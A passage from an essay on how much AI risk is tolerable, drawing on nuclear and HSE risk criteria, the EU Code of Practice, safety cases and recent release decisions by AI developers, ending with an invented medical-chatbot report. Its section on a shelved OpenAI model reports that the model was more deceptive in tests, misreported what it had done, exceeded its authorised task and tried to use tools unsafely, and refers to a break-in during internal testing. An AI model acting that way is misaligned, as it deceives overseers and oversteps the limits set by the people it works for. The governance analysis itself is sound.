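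Suppose a factory exposes each of 500 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, which is one death per century on average. A new valve would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing a tenth of a death on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000. The factory should clearly buy it for £150,000 and probably for £300,000, but not for £5 million. It can't refuse to buy the valve merely because each neighbour's yearly risk is already below 1 in 10,000.

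The figures are based partly on risks people were already putting up with. According to Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because high-risk groups of workers faced about that risk at the time. This doesn't show that the workers had a fair choice about it. The lower ceiling for the public is easier to defend, because neighbours of a factory earn no wages from it and have little control over how it runs.

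HSE also held a consultation, which drew more than 150 responses. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that the responses were mostly favourable and identified no area where the criteria would cause difficulty. This is HSE's own summary, and many responses combined the views of several interested parties, so it is better evidence that organisations accepted the criteria than that the public did.

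The British ceiling for the public is 200 times the American objective for prompt deaths. The two are compatible because the British figure is a limit that nobody may exceed and the American figure is a goal. Anyone who borrows a figure from these fields for AI should say whether it is a limit or a goal.

### What AI lacks

Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor partly because they have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI developers have nothing comparable for the worst harms. Yu and colleagues found that AI safety benchmarks do not give calibrated measures of how likely or severe harm is. For ordinary harms, they could make a rough estimate of a medium-sized platform's liability, about $10,000 a year under typical assumptions. The same method would not work for a biological attack, because nobody knows how many people will attempt one or how bad a rare success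 would be.

Missing data are a weak reason for not stating a risk tolerance. When the NRC's advisers recommended numerical goals in 1979, they admitted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but they still thought numbers would give that judgement a yardstick. An AI developer could similarly announce that it will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to 1,000 deaths. If its experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the developer would know the risk was too high without knowing which expert was right.

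AI also lacks anyone with settled authority to choose the number, whereas Congress gave that job to nuclear regulators in 1954. Khlaaf and West argue that governments have not agreed on tolerable levels of AI risk, so developers have set levels that suit themselves. They cite the engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Starr did recommend a ceiling for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, but as advice to the decision-makers.

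### Acceptance criteria and safety cases

The European Union comes closest to requiring a stated tolerance. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign the safety chapter agree to set "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and follow these steps:

1. For each serious risk, the developer defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
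2. The developer explains how the tiers determine whether a risk is acceptable.
3. It adds a safety margin, for example because its tests may not have drawn out everything the model can do.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it.

Suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where novices complete a dangerous task twice as often as with older tools, and adds a 25% margin to its trial results. If a trial finds a ratio of 1.6, the adjusted ratio is 2.0, and the developer should treat the tier as reached.

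The code requires a developer to explain how it decided that a risk is acceptable, which gives outsiders something to check. But the developer still chooses the tier and the margin, so two companies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model while both following the code. A tier also describes an ability, like the capability thresholds in company policies, so outsiders won't know how many expected deaths the developer is willing to accept unless it publishes a number.

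A safety case can make that number explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use and setting. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, the main claim might be that offering it with filters on the developer's website adds less than a stated amount to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. To support that claim, the developer could argue that the model gives novices little help, that the filters stop most requests for such help, and that staff would notice a persistent attacker. Each argument needs its own evidence, so a critic who doubts the filters can see how much of the case depends on them.

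The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must already be safe. A developer whose earlier models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption.

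Khlaaf and West object that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" and loosened its meaning. Their objection is fair when a safety case covers a model in general, without specifying a use or a tolerable level of risk. It applies less to a case like the one above, which specifies both.

### Two ratings and a shelved model

Anthropic rated the risk from its Claude Opus 5 model "very low" in July 2026 and the risk from Opus 5.5 "low" in September. The change could mean that the newer model is more dangerous, that Anthropic was less sure of its evidence, or that its staff had begun to use the words differently. Readers can't tell which from the labels alone, so they have to look at the reasoning behind each rating.

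People attach very different numbers to words for probability. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Such differences matter even more when the probability is small and the harm is huge. Many people would call a yearly chance of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million "very low". If the event would kill a million people, the first chance means an average of 100 deaths a year, and the second means an average of one death every ten years.

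A verdict also needs a threshold as well as a rating. Anthropic released both models, so it evidently found both ratings acceptable, but the ratings don't show what it would have found unacceptable. An outsider could test the decision more easily if Anthropic said which rating would block a release and what range of probability each rating covers.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. That agreement is much better support than the company's word alone, but it doesn't cover a model that came out in September.

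OpenAI reached the opposite kind of verdict on 28 September, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks.

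The model had also improved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. She said safety and alignment involve a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users about its work. The two changes may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep. OpenAI evidently decided that greater persistence did not make up for less honesty and restraint, a decision that depended on how much it valued each quality as well as on test results.

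The decision meant that the model fell short of OpenAI's standard for a product, not that it had crossed a capability threshold or was likely to cause a catastrophe. The decision also doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough for OpenAI's own staff to use. According to Rai, Jain said the bar is particularly high for models released to users, yet the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test.

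Jain's reported remarks include no score or passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models would have passed the same test. They do have some reason to believe the verdict, because announcing it meant that OpenAI gave up a planned product. A company has an obvious motive to be lenient when judging its own model, so a refusal is more credible than an approval based on equally private evidence. However, a company might also have unstated commercial reasons for a delay.

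### Who should decide

The developer knows the model best and can act fastest. OpenAI could stop a release within weeks of its tests, while the NRC took seven years to settle on two numbers. But a developer earns money from a release and other people bear much of the risk, so its judgement of how much risk they should accept deserves the least trust.

A regulator can act for those people and hold every company to the same standard, which also removes the worry that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. But it has to find staff who understand the technology, and its rules have to last longer than the models they apply to. The NRC's approach suggests a way to write lasting rules. A regulator could fix the tolerable risk, which needn't change with every model, and leave the tests to guidance that it can revise quickly.

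An outside auditor can see confidential evidence and has no product to sell. The case for auditors is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether the tests were competent and whether the company followed its own policy. An auditor has no better claim than anyone else to decide how many deaths are tolerable. Auditors also vary in how independent they are. OpenAI's agreement with METR gave the company the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and even without such a right, an auditor that depends on a company's fees or goodwill may soften its criticism.

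The public has the best claim to set the tolerable level, because it bears the risk. The NRC's advisers called setting the criteria a "predominantly social and political task". HSE wrote in a later edition of its 1988 account of nuclear risks that many people were already worried and ought to have accurate information, in answer to the objection that public discussion only stirs up worries. But it is hard to find out what the public accepts. A majority may vote for a risk that falls mainly on a minority, which is one reason to set a ceiling on the risk to any one person, as the British bands do. A model released in one country can also harm people who had no vote there.

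A legislature could set the tolerable level of risk after public debate, a regulator could turn it into criteria, the developer could supply the evidence, and an auditor could check that evidence. At present the developer does most of this work.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

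An evaluator who tests a model may find a danger that the company missed, while an auditor who checks internal controls may find that everyone followed the procedure, even if the procedure allows too much risk. To judge either promise, a reader needs to know who chooses and pays the outsiders, whether they see models before release and before internal use, and whether they can publish without permission. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic shows that access can lead to public disagreement. But it began in August at the latest, before the September promises, so it isn't evidence that the companies are keeping them.

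### Conditions that depend on "safely"

People sometimes make safety a condition without saying what would satisfy it. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The word "safely" in the scientists' condition involves a decision about how much risk is tolerable. The two conditions therefore only partly match Starr's division of labour, in which scientists assess the risk and the public decides whether to take it. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, they could still disagree about whether 1% counts as safe.

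Still, there are good reasons to leave the word undefined. The signatories had very different politics and worries, and many would probably have refused to sign a statement that included a specific number. Governments could likewise agree on Resolution 1373 because it did not define terrorism. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a definition written now might cover the wrong dangers. A precise definition would also give developers a target to train toward.

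Nuclear law shows that a safety standard can work for decades without a general definition. In 1990 the NRC decided that it didn't need one for "adequate protection" and would judge each plant and site individually. Meeting the regulations normally counts as adequate protection, but if someone discovers an unforeseen hazard, the commission can demand more than the regulations require, which a fixed definition might have prevented.

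Definitions can also fail for technical reasons. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large." The NRC's staff spent several years trying to write a definition. In 1993 they concluded that at that frequency any definition would be far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, and the commission let them stop. The NRC switched to measures that engineers could calculate, such as how often a reactor's core would suffer damage.

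In both cases, though, a particular body had the legal power to decide what the words required. The superintelligence statement names nobody who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus. This vagueness favours the ban, because opponents of development can always say that the condition isn't met. If a law allowed companies to build superintelligence as long as they did so safely, the same vagueness would favour the companies.

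A government that adopted the statement could set the procedure without defining "safely". It could specify which scientists to ask, what share of them must agree for a broad consensus, and which harms they should estimate. It could then show the public those estimates and ask whether the risk is worth taking.

### A model report

A report on a particular system needs to be more definite because somebody will act on it. The example below is about Heron 3, an invented chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. A regional health service is deciding whether to replace Heron 2 with Heron 3, and expects 2 million conversations a year.

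| What to state | Entry for Heron 3 |
|---|---|
| Working definition | Heron 3 is safer than Heron 2 if it gives fewer dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations. An answer is dangerous if following it could put a patient in hospital. |
| Rivals considered | Patient groups also count refusals of reasonable questions, because people may go without help. Some staff wanted to include misuse, such as questions from poisoners. The service did not test for misuse and makes no claim about it. |
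| Evidence | Pharmacists reviewed 10,000 conversations with each version in a shuffled order, without knowing which was which. Dangerous answers fell from 40 to 22 (95% interval for the fall: 3 to 33). Refusals of reasonable questions rose from 300 to 600. |
| Where the verdict flips | Heron 3 is worse for anyone who thinks a dangerous answer is less than about 17 times as bad as a needless refusal. Sampling error in the dangerous answers alone gives a range of about 9 to 115. The yearly total of dangerous answers would also exceed Heron 2's if use grew beyond about 3.6 million conversations. |
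| Accepted risk | About 9 hospital admissions a year, in return for advice at night and at weekends. The estimate assumes that dangerous answers lead to admissions as often as they did with Heron 2, which had 16 linked admissions last year. The service will withdraw Heron 3 if reviewers link more than 15 admissions to it in any 12 months. |
| Who accepted it | The health service's board, by seven votes to two, after a public meeting. The developer supplied data but had no vote. The two dissenters thought that patients turned away at night would come to more harm than the review had measured. |

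The break-even weight of 17 comes from dividing the 300 extra refusals by the 18 fewer dangerous answers. Readers who reject the board's decision can use it to tell whether they dispute the weights or the data. The withdrawal rule matters because the estimate of 9 admissions could be wrong. If the estimate is right, a year's total would exceed 15 by chance about once in 45 years, so the board should take such a result seriously.

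The board could put all this in one sentence for the press: "Heron 3 gives fewer dangerous answers about medicines than Heron 2 but turns away more people, and we have accepted a risk of about nine hospital admissions a year so that patients can get advice at any hour."
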